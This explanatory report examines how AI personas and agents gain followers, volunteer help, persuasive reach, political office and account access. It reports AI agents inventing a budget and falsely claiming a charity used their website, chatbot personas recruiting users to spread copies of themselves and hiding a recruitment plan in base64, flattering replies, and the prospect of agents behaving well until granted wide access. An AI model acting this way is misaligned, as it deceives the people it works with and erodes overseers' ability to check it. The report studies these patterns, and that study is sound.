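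In the second half of 2026, Vedal987 was still adding things to sell. Neuro-sama and Evil Neuro performed at a fan convention in Shanghai in July, and on 16 November each released a five-song record made by human songwriters and producers. A concert in Hollywood is due on 19 December. The audience had also spread beyond Twitch, with 1.13 million followers on the Chinese site Bilibili and 1.01 million on Twitch. That gives Vedal987 some protection if one platform bans the channel, as Twitch did for two weeks in January 2023.

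### Singers, companions and influencers

People outside the business have seen the earnings of few other AI personas. Most of the figures circulating for AI influencers aren't good evidence of income, because they come from the agencies that own the influencers or from marketing firms that multiply a follower count by an assumed fee per post.

The singer Xania Monet is an exception, because streaming services count plays and pay known rates. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the words, produces the recordings with the AI music generator Suno, and releases them under Monet's name. In September 2025 the music magazine *Billboard* estimated that the songs had earned about $52,000 in less than two months. Record companies then competed for a deal, with one offer reportedly reaching $3 million, and Jones signed with Hallwood Media. At the songs' early rate, they would take nearly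 ten years to earn $3 million, so an offer that size is a bet on future popularity. It is closer to the paper value of a token than to money from listeners, although the artist can spend an advance.

CarynAI, a voice chatbot imitating the American influencer Caryn Marjorie, started with the audience she had already built. It charged fans a dollar a minute. According to an income statement that *Fortune* saw in May 2023, it took in $71,610 in its first week of testing, from slightly more than 1,000 users. Marjorie had about 1.8 million followers on Snapchat, so well under 0.1% of them paid, but those who did spent around $70 each. In the formula for a single request, the response share was tiny and the value per response was high. Curiosity raises first-week revenue, so multiplying it by 52 would give a very unreliable figure for the year. The revenue belonged to Marjorie and the company that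 built the chatbot.

### Do AI endorsers persuade as well as human ones?

Influencers usually make money from an audience through advertising, which depends on people acting on a recommendation. *Unreal influence* (Sands et al., 2022) compared how consumers respond to AI and human influencers. People were about equally willing to follow either kind. They trusted the AI influencer less as a source, but said they would be more likely to tell others about it.

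This suggests that an AI persona may find it easier to gain an audience than to sell to it. Truth Terminal fits this pattern, since it became famous because people shared its jokes, and hardly anybody needed to believe what it said. People are probably willing to talk about an AI influencer partly because it is new, and that novelty should fade as such characters become common. Sands and colleagues measured what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than sales.

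Lower trust does little harm when fans already know what they are buying, as with a subscription to Neuro-sama's channel. It is a bigger problem when an AI recommends skin cream, because the AI can't have tried it. The largest documented sums here came from selling the performance or from speculation around it, neither of which requires much trust from the audience.

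## Will people work for an AI they follow or trust?

Spending a Saturday picking up litter at an AI agent's suggestion is a much bigger favor than subscribing to Neuro-sama's channel, which takes a few seconds and a few dollars. Agents need bigger favors like this because they can't sign a lease, carry a box or, in many cases, get past a website's test for robots.

An agent that needs people to do work can pay them, ask fans who enjoy following it, or ask believers, who may, for example, think it is conscious and has interests of its own. *My Pitch for the AI Village*, which argues for a public experiment with AI agents, includes all three groups in its forecast of success by late 2027: three paid human employees, hundreds of "cult followers" and a million fans. Employees will probably stop working when the pay stops, fans when the project gets boring, and believers when they lose faith in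 the AI.

### What the AI Village asked people to do

The nonprofit Sage started the AI Village in April 2025, from an idea by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Sage's AI Digest team gave four agents a computer each, internet access and a group chat, and let the public watch them pursue a goal. The agents had public accounts and told people they were AIs. The team has since added many more agents and changed the goal every few weeks. Several goals depended on people outside the project.

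| Date | Goal | Result | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Raise money for charity | $1,984 | Viewers advised the agents and were the main donors |
| May–June 2025 | Celebrate a story with 100 people | 23 came | Staff ended the venue search, and a volunteer hosted |
| February 2026 | Clean up a park | 13 signed up | A fan publicized the cleanup and brought a group |
| 2026 | Raise money for charity | $510 | Viewers could no longer message the agents |
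| June 2026 | Hold an event | 15 came | An organizer signed for the venue and ran errands |

Claude models wrote the summaries behind the February and June 2026 rows, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors.

The two fundraisers come closest to a test of how much the audience mattered. The 2026 agents were much more capable and made several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, yet they raised only about a quarter as much as the 2025 agents. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to viewers being less excited to follow along, partly because they could no longer join the chat and partly because AI agents were no longer new. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, whereas GPT-5.4 gained barely ten in 2026.

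The agents' choices also hurt the second campaign. They promoted it mostly to other AIs. Kozobarich writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents put more effort into proving the donation links were genuine than into finding donors, because they worried people would not trust an appeal run by AI. We can't tell how much of the drop came from the smaller audience alone.

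Even the first campaign raised less than it cost. According to *Season Recap of the Village*, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, while running them cost about $3,700 a month. AI Digest was testing what the agents could do and never presented the campaign as an efficient way to raise money. It did not ask donors why they gave, so some may have given because they liked the agents and others because they supported the charities.

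The 2025 event depended on people stepping in. OpenAI's o3 invented a budget, and the agents spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that never existed. A viewer offered to phone a venue for them, and staff eventually told them to stop looking for a venue and choose a park. Larissa Schiavo then answered a tweet from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and volunteered to host. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* counts 23 people at the event and describes it as the first organized by AI.

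A year later, AI Digest assigned Schiavo, an experienced organizer, to help from the start. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), she found the venue, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and set up the room. More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 did. The agents drew fewer people than in 2025, even with newer models and Schiavo's help.

The park cleanup comes closest to ordinary volunteer labor. Nobody responded to the agents' formal requests for human helpers. Then a fan with the username bearsharktopus-dev offered to publicize the project on Tumblr. She brought a group of four and, before the planned date, cleaned a different park, in Philadelphia, on her own initiative. Another volunteer signed up after reading an agent's article on why parks stay dirty. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* ends on the Friday before the main cleanup, so it gives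 the number of sign-ups, 13, but not the number of people who came. If they showed up at the same rate as the guests in June, about three came.

People with no prior interest in the agents gave them almost no help. The agents emailed more than 50 charities about a website they had built to help people find benefits. AI Digest recorded no replies, though Kozobarich mentions a rejection, probably automated, from one charity. The agents later told other people that this charity was using their website. They also sent an unsolicited thank-you email to the programmer Rob Pike, whose reaction the software developer Simon Willison describes as rage.

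The agents also wasted some of the help they got. In September 2025 they set out to recruit 126 people for a psychology experiment and got 39. According to *Research Robots*, they had forgotten to include the experimental condition, so the answers could not test anything. Another time, staff gave them a tool for requesting human help in the physical world and asked for ideas. Within five minutes, according to Kozobarich, they had turned a scavenger hunt into a worldwide scheme with buried time capsules and an analytics dashboard.

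### People who post on behalf of a chatbot character

The Village's helpers mostly seem to have found the agents fun. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who were much more committed. Adele Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and found a pattern that took off in April 2025, mostly among people using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user would announce that their chatbot had "awakened", start posting its texts, and gradually stop posting about anything else. Lopez calls these chatbot characters Spiral Personas, after the mystical "Spiral" that many of them wrote about.

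Some users then spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, and saved "spores", files that would let their own character continue on a different model. They founded discussion groups and websites, and published long manifestos, often explicitly to get them into the training data of future models. Many campaigned for AI rights, and in August 2025 some joined the campaign to bring back GPT-4o.

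This could be a lot of unpaid work. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly shut down the posts, but this did little to discourage the people posting them. Users also carried messages between AIs by copying each one's reply into the other's chat, and one user joked about being used as "copy and paste bots". One pair of AIs switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read without decoding it. Lopez decoded the exchange and found a recruitment plan, with a schedule that works out at about 30 posts a week across three sites. Lopez does not report that anyone carried out the plan.

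The public posts are good evidence that people did this work, but the evidence about how common it was is much weaker. Lopez searched for accounts that fitted the pattern, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of chatbot users behave this way. In the 2025 post, Lopez called projects "a very consistent development", but in a March 2026 update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez puts them at about 30% of cases, without giving the number of accounts. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking have stopped posting this material since OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025. The retirement may be the reason, but people also drop online hobbies for other reasons, and there is no comparison group.

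It is even harder to tell who was directing the work. Lopez thinks the character was directing it, partly because many of these users had never seemed likely to start such a project. The best evidence would be the private conversations that led up to each project, but Lopez found only a few transcripts. In some, the user began by pasting in someone else's seed prompt. Lopez also notes that users with very different interests posted about the same themes, and that most seem to have done so independently. But most were talking to the same model, and seed prompts were circulating online, so the similarity is weak evidence of a purpose behind the posts.

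A reader who replied to the original post objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that if these users believed they were helping a sentient being in trouble, "misguided altruism" was enough to explain their behavior. The reader compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Lopez agreed that most users acted from altruism or curiosity, but said that the AI had also inflated their sense of their own importance, and that a relationship can be parasitic even when the host is willing.

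*Persona Parasitology* keeps the biological analogy but argues that the underlying idea is what spreads and the character is only a symptom. A character could then be entirely sincere and friendly while the idea behind it did harm, and no one would need to direct the work. If this account is right, distinct versions suited to different ways of spreading should have appeared by late 2026. If the phenomenon still looks uniform by then, the analogy has failed.

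Asking the AI does not settle the matter. After six months of believing that ChatGPT might be conscious, one user asked it whether any of it had been real. ChatGPT replied that it had been trying to please, but Lopez points out that this answer may have been another attempt to do so.

### Agents that pay for errands

RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026, is a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for jobs in the physical world. An agent can search workers' profiles, message workers and post jobs with a budget. The site holds payments in escrow until the job is done, so workers don't have to rely on the agent's promise to pay, and the agent has less need for a good reputation.

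The company's headline numbers are registrations. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 70,000 people when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, and that just 13% of users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to get paid. The claim later rose to over 500,000, according to heise online's *Rent a human*. Liteplo's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page cites $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. That figure is the company's income rather than workers' earnings, and it equals about four cents for each of the 500,000 claimed users.

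RentAHuman also has fewer AI employers than its name suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found that 99 of 303 sampled job postings (32.7%) had come through the software channels that agents use, and people running scripts could have posted some of those. Heise online found that humans had written some of the requests, and that some were nonsense, probably posted to feed the hype. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. None of these figures counts completed, paid jobs, so there is no good evidence yet that agents hire people this way in significant numbers.

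When an agent hires someone, it isn't legally the employer. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an agent has no legal identity, so the contract must belong to its developer, the account's owner or the platform, and the law has not settled which.

### Could money have bought the same work?

Most of what Lopez's users did took little skill. The AI wrote the text, and the person supplied time and a human account. A human account is useful because Reddit and Twitter both suspended Village agents for being bots, but an operator could also pay someone for the use of one. Mehta and Deshkumar found credential fraud and identity impersonation among the abuses on RentAHuman, so people are already trying to hire others to lend their identities.

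Suppose a devoted user makes 30 posts a week, each taking five minutes, and that a hired person would charge $15 an hour for the same work. That user saves the operator $37.50 a week. A thousand such users would save $37,500 a week, which is substantial, but an operator with an income like Truth Terminal's could pay for some of the work.

Sincerity is harder to buy. Someone who campaigns for AI rights out of conviction is more persuasive than someone known to be paid for it, for the reason Arrow gave about buying trust. The same is true of an audience. Hiring fifteen people to stand in a room would have cost very little, but it wouldn't have shown whether anyone wanted to come.

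The more skilled help in these cases came from very few people. Schiavo ran two events a year apart, and bearsharktopus-dev recruited volunteers when the agents could not. Organizers and publicists can be hired to do the same work, so the agents' appeal only saved them a fee here.

Pay has a clearer advantage when the work is dull or has nothing to do with the AI. The park volunteer chose her own park, and nobody answered the agents' formal requests. Nearly all the projects Lopez lists concern the characters' own rights, survival or ideas, so it is hard to tell whether an AI is directing its followers or they are doing what they enjoy. Better evidence would be a group of fans who kept doing a tedious job, unrelated to the AI, because it had asked them to.

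Devoted users may also be hard to combine into a workforce. An essay on worldecology.info (2026) argues that each person's bond with their own AI is far stronger than their bonds with other users. If a thousand people each look after a different character, they can all post about the Spiral, but each character still has only one person working for it.

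## Can an AI turn credibility into political influence?

Voting for a candidate takes less effort than cleaning a park, but a vote has an effect only when many people in the same place vote the same way. The users Lopez describes are scattered, so they would make a poor voting bloc. A single persona with a large following might do better. An AI could also gain influence without any followers, by changing people's opinions in conversation, by holding public office or by advising someone who does.

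### Persuading strangers

The best evidence on opinions comes from experiments in which the AI had no standing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

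The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed opinions more than the debaters or any other group did.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
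| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters spent eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they showed no clear improvement. Without restrictions, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

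The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, persuasiveness closely followed the number of claims a persuader made, and less closely the number of *accurate* claims. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

The fourth experiment used real money. After a conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, the bonus was a small windfall from the researchers, and people may be more careful with their own savings.

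The AI succeeded without a reputation. It had no name, history or following, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. An operator who rented the same model could expect similar results on the first day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the human persuaders were strangers too, so the AI may not outperform people whose audience already knows and trusts them. The study also did not test an AI that had earned trust, which might do better than an anonymous one.

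Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, though the 0.4 could easily be chance. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. To sustain a change in opinion, an AI would probably have to talk to people again, and people are more likely to return to an AI they like or find useful. An AI's standing could therefore matter over time even if it added nothing to any single conversation.

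### Persuading regular users

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who used the same AI for months. They built a chatbot app and had registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when there was a natural opening. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one conversation in which a separate chatbot openly challenged their view.

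Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When Velez and colleagues treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes-or-no vote, the covert arguments shifted 1% of the vote and the open conversation shifted 21%. The 95% confidence interval for the covert shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so that shift may have been zero.

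One reason for the difference is that people seldom encountered the covert arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention of it, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the app. But this explains only part of the difference, because adjusting for people who never received an argument raises the estimate to only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

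The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open version. An earlier test on the same app suggests that sustained conversation on the subject matters a lot. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favorably to some of them. Those users' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later.

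Timing probably also exaggerates the contrast. People answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old by then. Since most of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded, the gap between 1 and 21 might well have narrowed over time too. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but canceled it because the covert effect was so small. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

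The familiar chatbot barely moved people and the unfamiliar one moved them a lot, but their arguments also differed in length, timing and openness, so the comparison doesn't show that trust is worthless. Within the covert group, people who had trusted the app beforehand moved more than those who had not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but this difference could easily be chance. Average trust in the app after four weeks was only 3.42 out of 5, and nobody had followed it for years as some fans have followed Neuro-sama. Neither study tested an established persona, so we don't know whether the same open argument would work better coming from an AI that people already follow.

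The app also lost some goodwill by making covert arguments, although users did not trust it measurably less. Users were more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These effects were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but the benefit was small too. In the formula for a single request, this lost goodwill is the future standing lost by asking.

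An assistant gets few chances to discuss politics openly because its users rarely bring it up. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026, in which about 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. An assistant that brings up politics unprompted attracts attention, as Grok, the chatbot on X, did in May 2025 when it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball.

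A persona with an audience has more freedom, because its followers have chosen to listen and it can pick the topic. Reputation may therefore matter more for getting people to listen to a whole argument than for making the argument convincing.

### Does it matter that people know it is an AI?

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups.

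Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories worked whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. This is evidence against the idea that AI persuasion will weaken once people learn to recognize it.

People react more strongly to perceived bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party before it tried to correct a mistaken belief about the economy. The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, which is direct evidence that an AI's reputation can change how persuasive it is.

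A persona that campaigns openly might therefore lose influence over followers who support the other side. These experiments all used ordinary chatbots or single messages, so they didn't test how loyal fans would react.

### Getting followers to vote

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information, the kind that changes opinions most, did less to prompt political action. In *The Influence Evolution*, Muñoz and Pericàs Riera (2025) write that all influencers build "mobilization potential", which they can use to sell products or spread beliefs. Human creators are the best available benchmark for how much of this potential turns into votes.

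*How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics* (2025), by Chmel, Kim, Marshall and colleagues, reports a field experiment from the 2024 American election campaign. The researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December. Some participants were assigned creators who posted mainly about politics, and others creators who mentioned it only occasionally. The researchers also paid some participants for doing well in quizzes on the creators' posts.

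Among participants with this incentive, both kinds of creator shifted policy views to the left. The mainly political creators had more effect on how people voted, but participants found the mostly apolitical creators more trustworthy, and each political video from those creators had a larger effect.

This is the closest evidence we have that trust earned through entertainment can produce political influence. It suggests that a persona like Neuro-sama, which people watch for fun, could be more persuasive per message than an openly political bot. But the researchers did not assign trust at random, and the two kinds of creator differed in other ways, including how they talked about politics. An AI persona might also start at a disadvantage, because Sands and colleagues found that people trusted an AI influencer less than a human one.

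The YouTuber Fidias Panayiotou shows how far a human creator can get in politics. In June 2024, aged 24, he won one of Cyprus's six seats in the European Parliament as an independent, with about 19% of the vote. He was best known for stunts, such as a campaign to hug Elon Musk, and had said openly that he knew little about politics.

Panayiotou had more than two million subscribers, over twice the population of Cyprus, but received about 71,000 votes. Most of his subscribers lived elsewhere and could not vote for him, so his votes divided by his subscribers would be a very poor measure of how willing they were to help. The same would be true of an AI persona with a worldwide audience. His win is also a poor guide to a typical creator's chances, because creators who run and lose get much less attention.

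AI was common in the 2026 American midterm campaign, mostly in advertising. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports more than 200 identified AI-made commercials. *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that many candidates were using AI to improve their own image and attack opponents, but its effect on turnout was unclear. Campaigns pay to show these commercials, so the characters in them don't need followers. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports of campaigns using AI to exchange text messages with voters, which requires the voters' phone numbers.

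There is no well-documented case from the midterms of an AI persona turning its own following into votes. In May 2025, Muñoz and Pericàs Riera wrote that no influencer was yet fully AI-generated, because humans still supervised the characters and made decisions for them. Agents have since become much more capable, so lack of autonomy is now a weaker explanation for why no such case has been well documented. AI users have organized for a cause, most visibly when they pressed OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, but that campaign was about the AI itself. Fake accounts can't vote, though a network of them can make a candidate look popular.

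### An AI on the ballot

Steve Endacott, a British businessman, ran for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion in 2024 as "AI Steve". Voters could talk to an AI version of him and suggest policies, and he promised to vote in Parliament as local people directed. The law required a human candidate, so Endacott would have held the seat. AI Steve attracted press coverage around the world but received only 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total.

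AI Steve's defeat is poor evidence about AI personas with an established audience, because AI Steve never had one. It had appeared only weeks before the election, whereas Panayiotou had spent years building an audience before he asked for votes. Most of the people who read about AI Steve did not live in Brighton, and its defeat shows that publicity is not enough to win a seat.

### Albania's AI minister

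The chatbot Diella became a government minister without facing voters. It started in January 2025 by helping Albanians use government services online. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as minister for artificial intelligence and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Tirana Times reports that the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella.

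When Diella's first speech to parliament was shown on a large screen, opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes, according to Fortune (2025). They then boycotted the vote on the new cabinet's program, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. Rama's majority could pass it whatever the public thought of Diella. A commentary in Social Europe argues that many Albanians saw the appointment as an empty gesture from a government they increasingly distrusted.

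Diella is called a minister, but its power to decide anything is much less certain. In February 2026, Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* described it as still a chatbot working within set limits. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu that there was no public evidence it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

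In February 2026, the project was chosen from more than 1,500 entries for an award at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. At home, the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for €1 million. She had agreed to lend her face and voice to the chatbot for a year and said that nobody had told her about the ministerial role. The government rejected her claim.

In December 2025, a court placed senior officials at the agency that built and runs Diella under house arrest in a corruption investigation. By August 2026, prosecutors were accusing them of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but nobody had yet been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

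Diella is only as credible as the agency that controls it, because people can be bribed to change its instructions. The government had hoped to benefit from the idea that a machine can't be bribed, but Mark Marku, a media scholar at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the allegations inevitably affect how people see the system.

Diella nevertheless kept its title. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that in November 2026 Diella presented a new system of centralized government purchasing in a video message. The same month, Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella in public procurement. A minister can stay in office without public trust if the prime minister wants to keep it, but he could also remove it whenever he liked.

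### Advising people in office

Albania also plans to give AI a less visible role, as assistants to members of parliament. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, 83 assistants will each serve one member, and the government expects them to be working by the end of 2026. They are supposed to record sessions, brief members on debates they missed, suggest responses during debates and answer questions about European Union law.

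These assistants could have more influence than a minister who reads out speeches, because an adviser gains power as people rely on it more. If all the assistants run on one system, whoever writes its instructions could slant the briefings of 83 members at once, a majority of the 140-seat chamber. This would work only if members relied on the briefings without checking the transcripts, though they would not need to admire the assistants.

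## How does trust in an AI turn into access?

An assistant that only briefs a member of parliament can influence what the member decides. If the member also lets it read and answer email, it can act before the member has decided anything. The assistant then has *access*, which comes in several forms. Permissions are what software lets an agent do, such as change the files in one folder. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys an agent uses to log in to other systems as its user. Access to data lets an agent read things even if it can't change them. An agent may also have the right to act without asking each time, which often matters most.

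Suppose a bookkeeping agent has the password to a firm's bank account but needs the owner's approval for each payment. If the owner tires of approving payments and turns off the requests, the agent becomes much more powerful with the same password. In the simple model of an adviser, reliance rises to 1 for those payments because every decision the agent makes takes effect.

A single person can give an agent access to a bank account, whereas selling an online course takes thousands of followers. In the formula for a single request, the number of people reached is one, but the value of the response can be very large. Users grant this access without being paid, because it makes the agent more useful and clicking "don't ask again" has no immediate downside for them. A persona has to persuade its followers again for each sale, but a permission stays in place until somebody withdraws it, so access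 granted on one busy afternoon can last for months.

### When Claude Code users stop approving each step

The best data on this choice come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Its default settings used to make it ask before each action, but users could switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.)

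Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". An agent that does good work for hundreds of sessions gives its user a reason to check less, though an agent that behaved well only until it had enough access would build the same record. Anthropic acknowledges that the default settings could also account for some of the rise. Everyone started with approvals on, so some people may have wanted auto-approval from the beginning and taken a while to set it up. The rise would still look gradual because people would find the setting at different times.

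Cautious users may also have dropped out. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, and 20 always auto-approve while 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users quit before session 750 and everyone else continues, auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behavior. Anthropic did not report how the same individuals changed over time, so this remains a possible explanation. The people who reached 750 sessions were certainly unusual, because they must have averaged about five sessions a day. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later.

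Dropout can explain the rise only if people differ in how much freedom they give an agent, and they do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between kinds of task explained only 2.1%. But individuals also change, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole rise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 33.6% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions had become less careful about them over time.

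The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still pay attention. But some of the rise is probably due to the change in settings, because users who auto-approve actions can't stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Users also interrupt for reasons other than checking the agent's work. About 32% of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

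Wu and colleagues found that developers who granted an agent more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample was not meant to be representative.

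### Trust or fatigue?

Users may approve an agent's permission requests because they trust it or because they are tired of being asked, and the approvals look the same. Later figures suggest that fatigue matters a lot. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans, so they were willing to say no when they had something substantial to judge. However, most of the requests were probably harmless, and a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading them.

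Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with an AI agent and replaced one of the agent's requests in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Either growing trust in the agent or habit could explain the drop, but habit seems more likely because a single session gives people little basis for a considered judgment. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was using these figures to justify a change to its product.

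In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. This figure is not comparable with the 20% and 40% figures, because it covers users at every level of experience and counts only the setting at the start of a session. About 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Convenience is a strong motive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

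There is also evidence of more deliberate delegation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. Users who seemed to be experts in the subject typically got 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. Since the people best able to judge the work gave the agent more to do at a time, their delegation doesn't look careless.

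On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans so that an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. In late October, the company said it would extend this default to most Claude apps the following week. The check may well be safer than review by a tired human, since it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. But the agent now gets by default the freedom that earlier users had to choose to give it, so any later rise in unsupervised work will be even weaker evidence of how much people trust it.

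### Agents with access to mail, files and money

Coding agents mostly work on files that their users know how to inspect, while personal agents handle mail, calendars and payments, often for people with no technical background. OpenClaw, a well-known personal agent, is free software released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. To act for someone, it needs account credentials, local files, third-party plugins and keys for AI services, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

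A user who trusts an agent with one task can give it access to far more than the task requires. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to reply to one email. The agent may then be able to see the rest of the mailbox, the user's contacts and calendar, and files on the computer. That is enough information to work out whom the user knows and when they are away.

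Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own experience with OpenClaw. Users who valued the agent's independence kept giving it more access. One was getting it a phone number and a debit card. Others set limits, including one who ran it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. People made most decisions about access when they installed the agent, before they had seen much of its work. We can't tell from the posts how common each choice is, because most users never write about their setup.

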